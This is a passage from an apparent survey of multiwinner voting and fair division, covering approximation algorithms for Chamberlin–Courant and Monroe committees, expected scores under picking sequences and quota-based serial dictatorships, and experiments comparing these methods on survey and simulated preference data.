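Suppose each voter counts her s best members instead of one. This rule, s-Borda, equals Chamberlin–Courant when s = 1 and k-Borda when s equals the number of seats. The circle argument also gives the expected places of the other members. The second arc ends at an expected place of 2(m + 1)/(K + 1), the third at 3(m + 1)/(K + 1), and so on. For a random committee, the places of a voter's s best members therefore add up, on average, to

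(s(s + 1)/2) · (m + 1)/(K + 1).

The Banzhaf algorithm never exceeds this sum, averaged over the voters. The greedy algorithm stays below 2s²(m + 1)/(K + 1), which gives a satisfaction ratio of at least 1 − 2s/(K + 1). With 99 seats and five representatives per voter, the guaranteed ratio is 90%. The bound becomes useless when s is more than half the number of seats, but the older bound of 1 − 1/e still applies. At s = K the problem is easy again, because the greedy algorithm elects the candidates with the highest Borda totals.

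With many representatives, unlike with one, a fast algorithm can find a committee much better than a random one whenever a far better one exists. The greedy algorithm can fail to do so. Suppose the voters form K/s equal groups, and each group ranks its own s favourites at the top and the other groups' favourites at the bottom. Electing all K favourites gives every voter her s top choices. But each favourite helps only one small group, so the greedy algorithm fills at least half the seats with candidates who appeal moderately to everyone.

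Munagala and colleagues get around this with a linear program whose solution may include fractions of candidates. Their algorithm reduces each fraction slightly, rounds the results to whole candidates to fill all but about K/√s of the seats, and fills the rest at random. Rounding can leave a voter with somewhat fewer good members than in the fractional solution, and the random members compensate for this. If s is large but small compared with K, the expected sum of places is at most three times the best possible plus a term of order s^(3/2) · log s · (m + 1)/(K + 1). For committees that are much better than random, this improves on the greedy bound by a factor of roughly √s.

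Bounds of this kind can hold even for the worst-off voter if preferences have a spatial structure. *Multiwinner Elections under Minimax Chamberlin-Courant Rule in Euclidean Space* (2022) assumes that voters and candidates are points in a space with a fixed number of dimensions, and that voters prefer nearer candidates. A fast algorithm can then find a committee that keeps every voter's sum of places to the order of (s²m/K) · log K. In one or two dimensions, the bound improves to the order of s²m/K, and in some elections no committee can achieve a better order.

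### Using an approximation to decide an election

If election officials announce an approximate result, a losing party may find a committee with a higher total and dispute the outcome.

Skowron and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid this. A law could name a particular algorithm, which would then become the voting rule, or officials could publish the ballots and invite anyone to submit a better assignment before a deadline. Faliszewski, Slinko and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation by Clustering Voters*, favour the second approach for political elections because competing parties have a strong reason to search for improvements. This approach requires publishing complete rankings, though, and a well-funded party can search harder than a small one.

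When an approximation algorithm is used as the voting rule, its axiomatic properties matter more than its approximation ratio. With equal groups of n/K voters, Algorithm A elects every candidate whom at least n/K voters rank first, which the exact Monroe rule does not always do. Such a candidate gives n/K voters the maximum score, so no other candidate can have a higher sum. Algorithm A can have assigned earlier winners only voters who rank them first, so this candidate's supporters are still unassigned. In the nine-voter election where Monroe and Chamberlin–Courant both leave out d, although three voters rank it first, Algorithm A elects d in the first round.

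Faliszewski and colleagues propose a clustering method for improving a committee. It assigns each voter to a committee member, replaces each member with the candidate who has the highest score among that member's voters, and repeats until nothing changes. In the four-ballot election, the greedy algorithm may return {a, c}, with c representing the two voters who rank b first. Replacing c with b immediately gives the best committee. In larger elections, the method can stop at a committee that is not the best because no single round of changes improves it, so Faliszewski and colleagues mix greedy and random steps when choosing the starting committee.

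## Expected scores when agents take turns picking goods

Almost every rule so far needs at least the top part of the agents' rankings, but people can often divide goods without them. A picking sequence fixes whose turn it is at each step, and that agent takes its favourite among the remaining goods, so the agents reveal only what they pick. Harvard Business School assigns courses to students in this way and reverses the picking order after each round, as Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2025) note in *Comparing the Fairness of Recursively Balanced Picking Sequences*.

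It is hard to choose a picking order before anyone knows how the agents rank the goods. *A General Elicitation-Free Protocol for Allocating Indivisible Goods* (Bouveret and Lang, 2011) evaluates an order by the scores agents can expect when their rankings are random. This requires a scoring vector, a probability distribution over rankings, and a way of combining the agents' expected scores, such as their sum, minimum or Nash product.

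### Three goods and two agents

Suppose two agents divide three goods, and each agent gets 3 points for its first choice, 2 for its second and 1 for its third. Their rankings are independent, and every ranking is equally likely. Under the order 1-2-1, agent 1 takes its first choice for 3 points. That good is also agent 2's first choice with probability 1/3, so agent 2 expects (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 2 = 2.67 points. The last good is equally likely to be agent 1's second or third choice, so agent 1 expects 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 points in total. Under the order 1-2-2, agent 1 gets 3 points and agent 2 gets the other two goods. The good agent 1 takes is worth an average of 2 points to agent 2, so agent 2 expects 6 − 2 = 4 points.

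The sum of expected scores is higher under 1-2-1 (7.17) than under 1-2-2 (7), but the worse-off agent's expected score is higher under 1-2-2 (3) than under 1-2-1 (2.67). The Nash product is 12 for both.

For longer orders, Kalinowski, Narodytska and Walsh (2013), in *A Social Welfare Optimal Sequential Allocation Procedure*, compute expected scores by working backwards from the last turn. With m goods, the first picker gets m points plus its expected score from the rest of the order with m − 1 goods. For every other agent, the good taken is random, which multiplies the agent's expected score in the smaller problem by (m + 1)/m. This is because a good ranked q from the bottom among the remaining m − 1 has the missing good below it with probability q/m, so its average score is q + q/m. Bouveret and Lang had conjectured that computing expected scores was NP-hard, since there are (m!)ⁿ possible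 combinations of rankings. The recursion needs only about nm steps for Borda scores, and a similar one needs about nm² steps for any other scoring vector.

### The alternation theorem

Kalinowski and colleagues also proved that strict alternation, 1-2-1-2 and so on, gives the highest expected sum of scores under these conditions:

- There are two agents and any number of goods.
- Scores fall in equal steps, as Borda's do, and an agent's score is the sum over its goods.
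- The rankings are independent, and all are equally likely.
- Each agent always takes its favourite remaining good.

The proof that no order has a higher total than alternation uses a stronger claim, that an order's total stays at or below alternation's even after either agent gets any number of consecutive extra turns at the front. Simply adding one turn at a time to the front of the order doesn't prove the result, because if we know only that a shorter order's total is no higher than alternation's, it could still overtake alternation when it gets one more turn.

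Alternation may not give the highest expected total when the steps between scores are unequal. With three goods and 2-approval scores of 1, 1 and 0, alternation yields an expected 1.5 points for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. The order 1-1-2 yields a higher total, with 2 points for agent 1 and 2/3 for agent 2. Kalinowski and colleagues conjecture that alternation is still best for convex scores, which have diminishing differences. They left the case of three or more agents open, although Bouveret and Lang's exhaustive search had found alternation best for three agents and up to ten goods.

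The theorem also covers expected utility when utilities are independent and uniform, the case in which Borda's equal steps are right on average.

However, the gain from choosing the best order is small. With six goods, the expected total is 26.4 points for alternation and 25.5 for 1-1-1-2-2-2. With 100 goods, alternation averages about 6,702 points, compared with 6,716.5 for the sum rule, which needs both complete rankings, and 5,050 for giving each good to a random agent. When there are many goods, any order that gives everyone one turn per round comes close to the maximum, so the total is a weak reason to prefer one such order to another.

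The picking order affects how the points are shared more than it affects their total. With five goods, alternation gives the agents 10.63 and 8 points on average, while 1-1-2-2-2 gives both exactly 9. No comparable theorem identifies the best order for the minimum score or the Nash product. Bouveret and Lang searched small cases exhaustively and conjectured that finding the best order is NP-hard in general. The survey *Fair Division* (2020) reports that the complexity remained open for three or more agents.

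### Asking everyone at once

*A Parallel Elicitation-Free Protocol for Allocating Indivisible Goods* (Huang, Lou and Wen, 2014) removes the fixed picking order. In each round of the "all-reporting" version, every agent names its favourite remaining good, and agents who name the same good draw lots for it. In the "loser-reporting" version, agents who lose a draw choose again before the others do, which guarantees everyone about the same number of goods.

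For two agents and up to ten goods, all-reporting had the same expected total score as the best fixed order. For three or four agents, its total was slightly higher. With three agents and five goods, for example, it was 20.38 points, compared with 20.03 for the best order. Huang and colleagues conjecture that this pattern holds for all convex scores. All-reporting also gave a higher minimum, meaning the lowest expected score of any agent, in every case they tested, sometimes by a wide margin. With three agents and five goods, each agent expects 6.79 points under all-reporting, while the best fixed order leaves one agent with 5.

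Most of that margin comes from the lottery. If the three agents draw lots for their positions and then alternate, each expects 20.03/3 = 6.68 points. Their final scores can still be unequal, as the three-good example shows. The last column gives the average score of whichever agent ends up with less.

| Procedure | Agent 1 expects | Agent 2 expects | Sum | Average of the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
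| 1-2-1 | 4.5 | 2.67 | 7.17 | 2.67 |
| 1-2-1, coin toss for first turn | 3.58 | 3.58 | 7.17 | 2.67 |
| 1-2-2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | **3** |
| All-reporting | 3.58 | 3.58 | 7.17 | 2.58 |
| Loser-reporting | 3.54 | 3.54 | 7.08 | 2.83 |

All-reporting ties for best when judged before the draws but is worst when judged after them, because an agent who keeps losing draws can end up with nothing. An egalitarian who cares about what agents actually receive should prefer 1-2-2 here.

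### Strategic picking

Agents who know each other's tastes may do better by leaving their favourite for later. Suppose the picking order is 1-2-1, agent 1 ranks the goods a, b, c and agent 2 ranks them b, c, a. If agent 1 starts with a, agent 2 takes b, and agent 1 ends with a and c and scores 4 points. If agent 1 starts with b, agent 2 takes c, and agent 1 still gets a and scores 5 points.

With two agents, one can find the strategic outcome by working backwards. Whoever has the last turn gets the good that the other agent ranks last, whoever has the turn before that gets the good that the other agent ranks last among the rest, and so on. In the example, this assigns a to agent 1, c to agent 2 and b to agent 1. Strategic play is thus sincere play with the order and the preferences reversed. Reversing an alternating order gives another alternating order, so Kalinowski and colleagues conclude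 that alternation also maximises the expected sum when both agents are strategic.

With three or more strategic agents, however, the division may be inefficient, and an agent can do worse by picking earlier, according to *Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes* (2017). When the number of agents is unlimited, computing the strategic outcome is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

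Agents can manipulate the parallel protocol too. In an example from Huang and colleagues, agent 1 ranks five goods a, b, c, d, e, agent 2 ranks them d, b, e, a, c, and agent 3 ranks them a, c, e, d, b. If agent 1 is sincere, it expects 4.83 points under all-reporting but may lose every draw. If it names b first, no other agent competes for b, so it is sure of 4 points. It can then name c and expect 5.5 points in total.

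### Several goods in one turn

A serial dictatorship with quotas removes the incentive to pick strategically. Agent 1 takes k₁ goods, then agent 2 takes k₂, and so on. Because each agent takes all its goods in one turn, it can do no better than take its favourites from those left. Bouveret, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Serial Dictatorships can be Fair*, cite Pápai's theorem that, when agents always prefer more goods to fewer, serial dictatorships with quotas are the only strategyproof rules that are efficient, treat all goods alike, and never let an agent change someone else's bundle without changing its own.

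Late pickers have less choice, and larger quotas can compensate them. By the recursion above, an agent who takes k of m goods after t have gone expects a Borda score of

(m + 1)/(m − t + 1) × [(m − t) + (m − t − 1) + … + (m − t − k + 1)].

For four agents and ten goods, Bouveret and colleagues find different best quotas for each objective:

| Objective | Quotas | Expected scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
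| Sum | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 27, 24.75, 15.4, 11 | 78.15 |
| Nash product | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 19, 18.33, 23.57, 16.5 | 77.40 |
| Minimum | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 19, 18.33, 17.29, 22 | 76.62 |

The quotas that maximize the sum of expected scores give early pickers more goods as well as more choice, because late pickers would gain less from an extra good. Compared with the quotas that maximize the minimum expected score, they raise the total by 2% and lower the worst-off agent's expected score by 36%.

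Fast algorithms exist here, unlike for general picking sequences. To maximize the minimum expected score, a greedy method repeatedly raises the quota of the agent with the lowest expected score. Raising a quota lowers the expected scores of all agents later in the order. This can reduce the minimum, so the method stores the best quotas found so far. For example, with two agents and scores of 50, 10, 4, 2 and 1, quotas of 1 and 3 give expected scores of 50 and 52.4. Giving agent 1 a second good would change these to 60 and 40.2, so the method returns to quotas of 1 and 3 and gives the leftover good to agent 2.

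For the sum and the Nash product, the algorithm fills in a table of the best result for the remaining agents after t goods have gone. This works if an agent's expected score depends only on its own quota and on t. That condition holds for independent rankings, identical rankings and the Plackett–Luce model, in which popular goods tend to rank high. It fails for the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it orders differently from a central ranking. With three goods and one choice of the model's parameter, the last agent gets its least favourite good with probability 0.440 if two agents took one good each, and 0.429 if one agent took both. One could instead sample many sets of rankings and look for the quotas with the highest average total, but Bouveret and colleagues use the covering puzzle with three-point sets to prove that finding these quotas is NP-hard.

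Requiring strategyproofness lowers expected scores modestly in this model. With two agents, Borda scores and many goods, the quotas that maximize the lower expected score are about 38% and 62% of the goods. Each agent's expected score is then about 62% of the total points it gives to all the goods, compared with about 67% when the agents alternate picks.

### Steeper scores and similar tastes

The best quotas depend heavily on the scoring vector. An earlier version of the work, *Thou Shalt not Pick all Items if Thou are First* (2023), finds that with lexicographic scores and the minimum as the objective, the last of five agents receives almost all the goods when there are many. An example with two agents and 300 goods shows why. If the first agent takes its j favourite goods, it gets all but 1/2ʲ of the total value, while the second agent loses each good with probability j/300. The lower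 of their expected scores is highest at j = 6, so the quotas are 6 and 294, whereas Borda scores give 115 and 185.

Similar tastes also make the quotas less equal. With two agents, ten goods and Borda scores, the quotas that maximize the lower expected score are 4 and 6 if the rankings are independent, and the agents expect 34 and 33 points. If the rankings are identical, the quotas are 3 and 7, and the agents get 27 and 28 points. The total is then 55 under any picking order, so the alternation theorem is no longer a reason to alternate.

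Bouveret and colleagues suggest estimating both the scores and the similarity of tastes from a survey. They asked 54 people each to rate 12 ice-cream flavours from a list of 62 on a scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings, from first choice to last, were 91.4, 76.6, 68.2, 56.9, 48.6, 41, 34.3, 26.1, 21.1, 16.5, 10.2 and 5.3. These averages are fairly close to Borda scores, with somewhat larger steps near the top. But individuals differed widely. One person's ratings were 100, 12, 11 and then all 0, while another's top ten were all at least 80.

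They also measured how far people agreed on each pair of flavours, on a scale from 0 for independent tastes to 1 for identical ones, and found 0.74. This is much weaker evidence of similar tastes than it seems, because completely independent tastes would have produced about 0.65. On average, only about two participants listed both flavours of a given pair, and a pair that only one person compared counts as full agreement.

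### Averages and particular cases

An expected score is a reasonable guide for an institution that must fix an order in advance and will use it many times, provided that the agents' rankings roughly follow the assumed distribution. It guarantees little for any single division. Kalinowski and colleagues give an example in which one agent ranks six goods a, b, c, d, e, f and the other ranks them a, f, b, c, d, e. Alternation yields 23 points in total, while the lopsided order 1-2-1-1-1-1 yields 25. *Welfare of Sequential Allocation Mechanisms for Indivisible Goods* (2015) studies how an organiser who knows the rankings could choose an order to suit them, but the agents would then have to reveal their preferences after all.

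Who gets which position can also matter, although all assignments of people to positions are equally good in expectation when rankings are random. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each take one of three goods. Ann ranks them a, c, b; Bob ranks them a, b, c; and Carol ranks them b, a, c. If they pick in the order Ann, Bob, Carol, they get 3, 2 and 1 points. In the order Bob, Carol, Ann, they get 3, 3 and 2.

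Celine and colleagues consider the worst case over all additive utilities instead of using probabilities. They prove that orders in which everyone picks once per round are the only ones that always keep envy within one good, meaning that removing some good from the envied agent's bundle would end the envy. The order 1-1-2-2-2 gives both agents an expected 9 Borda points but lacks this guarantee. If both agents value only the same two goods, agent 1 takes both and agent 2 gets nothing of value.

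They then compare these orders by how much of its maximin share each agent is sure to get. An agent's maximin share is the most it could secure by dividing the goods into n bundles and receiving the worst one. The best orders include those in which the agent who picks last in the first round picks first in every later round. Alternation is among the worst. When there are at least 3n − 1 goods, so is the back-and-forth order used at Harvard.

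## Experiments on real and simulated preferences

An approximation guarantee must hold for every possible set of ballots, so it can be far below what an algorithm usually achieves. To find out how the committee algorithms perform in ordinary cases, researchers have run them on rankings from surveys and competitions and on randomly generated rankings.

### Small elections with a known optimum

Skowron and colleagues used five sets of real preferences:

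- complete rankings of 10 kinds of sushi by 5,000 people;
- 5,000 partial rankings, each covering 10 of 100 kinds of sushi;
- ratings of films by Netflix users;
- preferences of 120 students among six university courses;
- rankings of about 20 figure skaters by nine judges in each of 48 competitions.

The experiments used sushi and film rankings, with any gaps filled in from the rankings of people with similar tastes. They also used ballots generated with three models: completely random rankings, the urn model and a mixture of five Mallows models.

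The experiments used 500 elections for each data set at each of two committee sizes, usually with 100 voters and ten candidates, and found the best committee by integer programming. The table shows average results for committees of three, or of two for the course data. The first four columns of figures compare an algorithm's total satisfaction with the best possible total. The last compares Algorithm C's Chamberlin–Courant total, which matched the optimum, with the total if every voter got their first choice.

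| Data | Monroe, Algorithm A | Monroe, Algorithm C | Chamberlin–Courant, greedy | Chamberlin–Courant, Algorithm P | Chamberlin–Courant, share of ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, 10 kinds | 0.94 | ≈1.0 | ≈1.0 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Sushi, 100 kinds | 0.95 | 1.0 | ≈1.0 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Films | 0.96 | 1.0 | ≈1.0 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Courses | 0.98 | 1.0 | ≈1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Skating | 0.99 | 1.0 | ≈1.0 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
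| Random | 0.94 | ≈1.0 | ≈1.0 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Mallows | 0.94 | 1.0 | ≈1.0 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Urn | 0.95 | ≈1.0 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The results for six seats were almost the same. Algorithm A's formula guarantees a ratio of only 28% with ten candidates and three seats, far below the actual ratios of 94% or more.

The Chamberlin–Courant ratios look more impressive than they are, because random committees also score well. By the formula for random committees, three members drawn from ten candidates give voters 81% of the ideal on average. With random ballots even the best committee reaches only 85%, so a random committee gets about 95% of the optimum. Real preferences are a harder test, because the best committee is much better than a random one. In the skating data Algorithm P reached 82% of the ideal, hardly more than a random committee would achieve. This is probably because the judges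 largely agree. With these numbers the algorithm treats a judge's top four skaters as equally acceptable, so once it has elected somebody whom all nine judges rank fourth or higher, its rule does not favour the skater they rank first.

Skowron and colleagues' figures for the greedy algorithm are not quite consistent. They list it at about 100% of the optimum for films, but in their comparison with the ideal it reaches 92%, while Algorithm C reaches 97%. Later experiments also found a clear gap between greedy committees and the best ones.

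### Large elections and short ballots

For larger elections, Skowron and colleagues could not compute the optimum, so they compared the algorithms only with the ideal. Varying the number of voters from 1,000 to 10,000 made almost no difference. With 1,000 voters and 50 winners among 100 films, Algorithm C reached 92.5% of the ideal under Monroe's rule, compared with the 66% guaranteed by Algorithm A's formula. The same comparison is of little use for Chamberlin–Courant, because when 30 of 100 candidates win, a random committee already averages 98% of the ideal.

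The experiments also used ballots cut off after the first few places, with every unlisted candidate worth 0 points. In the film data, Algorithms A and C came close to their best results when voters listed about 3 of 100 films. The worst-case formula for Algorithm P with 20 seats guarantees only 44% of the ideal when each voter lists three names. In small elections with artificial ballots, voters had to list about 40% of the candidates, or eight out of 20, for similar results.

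The film result deserves some caution because the computer filled in part of each ranking from the ratings of similar users, which may make the voters look more alike than they are. Agreement among voters helps short ballots under Chamberlin–Courant but hurts them under Monroe's rule, where each film can represent only a limited number of voters.

### Solving elections exactly, in 2013 and later

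The best-known negative result in these experiments is the slowness of the integer program. With 100 voters, 30 candidates and nine seats, it had not solved some Monroe elections after an hour, and with 200 voters, no run finished within a day. *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation is Easy in Practice* reported these failures in January 2013 and concluded that integer programming had very limited practical use. The tests used the free solver GLPK on a 1.46 GHz computer with 1.5 GB of memory.

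That conclusion is out of date for elections of this size. *What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?*, which first appeared in 2017, used integer programming to find exact Monroe committees in 40,000 simulated elections, each with 200 voters, 200 candidates and 20 seats. These elections had as many voters as the runs that failed and almost seven times as many candidates. The ballots came from a spatial model instead of film ratings, so part of the improvement may be due to easier elections. *DiRe Committee* (2021) still cites the old failures as evidence against integer programs.

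*DiRe Committee* also shows that diversity and representation constraints can make an easy committee selection rule hard to compute. With these constraints, k-Borda takes about as long as Chamberlin–Courant. Runs that finished within the 2,000-second limit took 566 seconds on average for these two rules and 724 for Monroe.

Fast algorithms are still necessary for large electorates, but they differ greatly in speed. On the 2013 computer, with 10,000 voters, 100 candidates and 30 seats, Algorithm A took 2.8 seconds for Monroe's rule and Algorithm C took five minutes. The greedy algorithm for Monroe took almost 90 minutes, while its Chamberlin–Courant version took 0.4 seconds.

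### Greedy, removal and Banzhaf

In *Effective Heuristics for Committee Scoring Rules*, Faliszewski, Lackner and colleagues (2018) compared several fast methods with exact solutions. They measured dissatisfaction, the more demanding test, by adding up the ranks that voters gave their best-placed committee members. Every election had 100 voters and 100 candidates. Half of the tests used completely random ballots. In the other half, voters and candidates were random points in a square, and voters preferred nearer candidates.

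Besides the greedy and Banzhaf algorithms, the experiments included simulated annealing and the removal algorithm. Simulated annealing starts with a random committee and swaps members at random. It keeps every improvement and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, though less often as it runs, which can help it escape from a mediocre committee. The removal algorithm drops candidates one at a time. For Chamberlin–Courant with ten seats, it first counts each voter's ten best members, then gradually fewer, until only the best one counts. The average place in the spatial elections is then 3% worse than the optimum, compared with 10% if the algorithm counts only the best member from the start.

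The greedy algorithm generally did worst. With ten seats and three representatives per voter, its sum of places in the spatial elections was about 18% above the minimum, while the Banzhaf and removal algorithms were never more than 10% above it in the tests with ten seats. Banzhaf was best for random ballots, and removal was better in the spatial elections. For Chamberlin–Courant, greedy was the weakest method up to about 20 seats. Beyond that, RangingCC was the weakest, although it belongs to the family of algorithms that had the strongest proven guarantee at the time.

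So the proofs available in 2018 were a poor guide to which algorithm to use. Later proofs by Munagala and colleagues fit the experiments better. With 100 candidates and ten seats, they guarantee an average place of at most 9.2 for Banzhaf and 18.4 for greedy. They also explain why Banzhaf does well on random ballots. At each step it chooses a candidate as if the remaining seats will be filled at random, which is a reasonable approximation when voters' rankings are unrelated.

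*Map of Elections* reports that Banzhaf's results are noticeably worse in the Walsh model, which draws single-peaked rankings at random, than in Mallows elections with a similar level of agreement. This matters little in practice if the preferences are exactly single-peaked, because a fast algorithm can then solve Chamberlin–Courant exactly.

Simulated annealing performed well throughout and took about a second per election. But Faliszewski and colleagues point out that if an agency used it to choose research proposals, rejected applicants could complain that the random choices might not have been truly random. An online shop choosing products for its home page does not have this problem.

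### Where the winners stand

To show what kind of committee a rule elects, which a score does not, *What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?* places voters and candidates on a plane, whose two dimensions might be views on taxation and immigration, and plots the winners of 10,000 elections for each of four distributions of opinion. Candidates and voters come from the same distribution, so each view has about the same share of the candidates as of the voters.

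k-Borda elects a tight group in the centre. This is a good shortlist, since the winners resemble one another and no voter ranks them near the bottom, but it would be a poor parliament. Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe spread their winners across the plane. Their committees are very similar here, because about 80% of Chamberlin–Courant's members represent between 7 and 13 voters even without a rule that they represent ten each. Harmonic Borda lies between the two extremes: it covers the central area fairly evenly and leaves out candidates with extreme views.

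To check individual elections, the study divides the plane into four quarters, counts the winners in each and computes the variance of the four counts. The distributions are symmetric, so a representative committee of 20 should have about five members in each quarter. If each winner fell into a quarter at random, the variance would average 3.75.

| Rule or algorithm | Uniform square | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
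| Monroe | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Algorithm A for Monroe | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| RangingCC | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| Greedy for Chamberlin–Courant | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Algorithm P | 2.55 | 2.42 |
| STV | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Harmonic Borda | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| SNTV | 3.29 | 3.28 |
| k-Borda | 4.61 | 4.74 |
| Bloc | 17.79 | 18.71 |

The high figure for k-Borda is misleading because all its winners are close to the centre, so a small shift can move several of them into another quarter. Bloc's figure reflects a real fault, since its winners often cluster on one side of the plane. Under the Gaussian distribution, which has the most voters in the middle, Bloc elects fewer candidates from the very centre than from a ring around it, because the many central candidates split the support there.

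Even Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe favour some positions for reasons unrelated to popularity. In the uniform square, candidates near an edge win more often because they have fewer close rivals. Candidates slightly further in win less often because an elected neighbour already serves their voters. Looking only at the rules' low variance would miss this pattern. STV has somewhat higher variance but follows the distribution of opinion more closely, so the study prefers it for parliaments.

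An approximation can add bias. The greedy algorithm for Chamberlin–Courant always gives the first seat to the Borda winner, who is nearly always in the centre, so its plots have a dark spot there that the exact rule's plots lack. By contrast, Algorithm A's winners matched the distribution of opinion slightly better than those of the exact Monroe rule, so the approximation may be preferable for electing a parliament.

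Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe choose different winners when voters and candidates come from different distributions. The study tested one such case, with voters spread over one square and candidates over another that partly overlapped it. Chamberlin–Courant's winners mainly covered the overlap, while more of Monroe's were concentrated in the corner nearest to most of the voters, because each voter needed a representative with free places.

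### Party seats and party points

In *Allocation Proportionality of OWA--Based Committee Scoring Rules*, Boratyn and Stolicki simulate elections with 3 to 10 parties and 1 to 24 seats per district. Each district has 1,024 voters, and each party nominates as many candidates as there are seats. Since a ranked ballot does not give one vote to one party, they compare a party's share of seats with the share of all points that voters give to its candidates. In a small example, party A has 34 of 60 Borda points, or 57%, and wins two of the three seats.

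In the spatial simulations, k-Borda was usually the least proportional rule. It favoured large parties, and adding seats did not make it more proportional. Bloc had the same fault to a lesser degree. Proportional approval voting, with each voter's top k candidates counted as approved, was usually the most proportional and improved as districts grew. Chamberlin–Courant was nearly as proportional when there were many parties, but could become much less so in large districts with few parties. Boratyn and Stolicki describe the direction of this error inconsistently, first as a bias towards small parties and later as a concentration of seats in fewer parties.

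The comparison between rules also depends on the points, because each rule is judged by the parties' shares of the points it uses. Suppose three parties compete for eight seats, and every voter ranks all eight of party A's candidates above the other 16. Both k-Borda and proportional approval voting elect party A's eight candidates. Party A has all the approvals, so the approval rule looks perfectly proportional. But party A has only 57% of the Borda points, since lower places earn points too, so k-Borda looks badly biased. Some of k-Borda's poor result may come from the measure. Repeating the simulations with a common standard for all the rules would be useful. Boratyn and Stolicki mention such a standard as an option for rules outside their class.

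### Questions instead of full rankings

Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon (2026), in *Query-Based Committee Selection*, try to recover the k-Borda committee without asking for complete rankings. They compare four kinds of question, which ask a voter to name the best candidate in a group, the worst, or both, or to split the group into a better and a worse half. Further questions then divide the groups that remain. Candidates whom a voter has not yet separated each get the average of the points for their places. For example, after a voter splits a, b, c, d into a better half {a, b} and a worse half {c, d}, a and b get 2.5 points each, and c and d get 0.5 each.

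Splitting gave the most accurate committees for a given budget in 5,000 elections of each of two types, all with 100 voters, 100 candidates and 50 seats. Dividing the budget equally among the voters usually worked better than questioning one voter completely before turning to the next. Questioning voters one at a time did better when they largely agreed, as one would expect, since one voter's complete ranking is then a good guide to the others.

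How much effort this saves depends on the assumed cost of a question. In the main cost function, splitting 100 candidates into halves costs 200 units and naming a single favourite costs 152. This seems to understate the relative effort of splitting, which requires a voter to sort through all 100 names. Under another function that Zimet and colleagues discuss but do not use in the experiments, the same questions cost 50 units and 1 unit. The committee size may also help splitting, because with 50 seats the first split directly identifies each voter's preferred committee.

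The splitting method recovered the exact committee at a budget of about 130,000 units. At the assumed prices, repeated splitting produces a complete ranking for about 1,340 units per voter, or 134,000 for all 100. Perfect accuracy therefore required nearly complete ballots, and the method saves much of the budget only if a few wrong members are acceptable. It also asks its questions according to a fixed plan, whereas Lu and Boutilier's regret method chooses each comparison based on earlier answers.

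### Tests that do not depend on Borda points

With few exceptions, these experiments score committees by the same positional points that the algorithms try to maximise. The results show that fast algorithms are good at maximising Borda totals, but not whether the people represented are satisfied. The film data would have allowed a partial check, because Netflix users rated each film from 1 to 5 and one could look up their ratings of the films that an algorithm assigned to them. Skowron and colleagues instead turned the ratings into rankings, so a user who gave twelve films the top rating appears to lose 11 points by getting the film ranked twelfth rather than the one ranked first. The course data partly avoid this problem. The students named three favourites without ordering them, so the experiment gave 3 points to each of these and 2, 1 and 0 to the rest.

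Ratings would provide evidence that does not come from the scoring function, although they are not utilities either, since one person's 4 may be another's 5. The closest existing test is the simulation by Caragiannis and colleagues, which used hidden utilities.

The experiments also provide little information about the worst-off voter, because Skowron and colleagues had no good algorithms for the egalitarian rules and left them out. Aziz, Faliszewski and colleagues later simulated egalitarian versions of five rules, including k-Borda and Chamberlin–Courant, in *Egalitarian Committee Scoring Rules* (2018) and presented the results graphically. The experiments do not cover alternatives with different capacities, such as the sport classes. They also treat all ballots as sincere, although a voter who knows how the greedy algorithm fills its first seat could rank candidates strategically.
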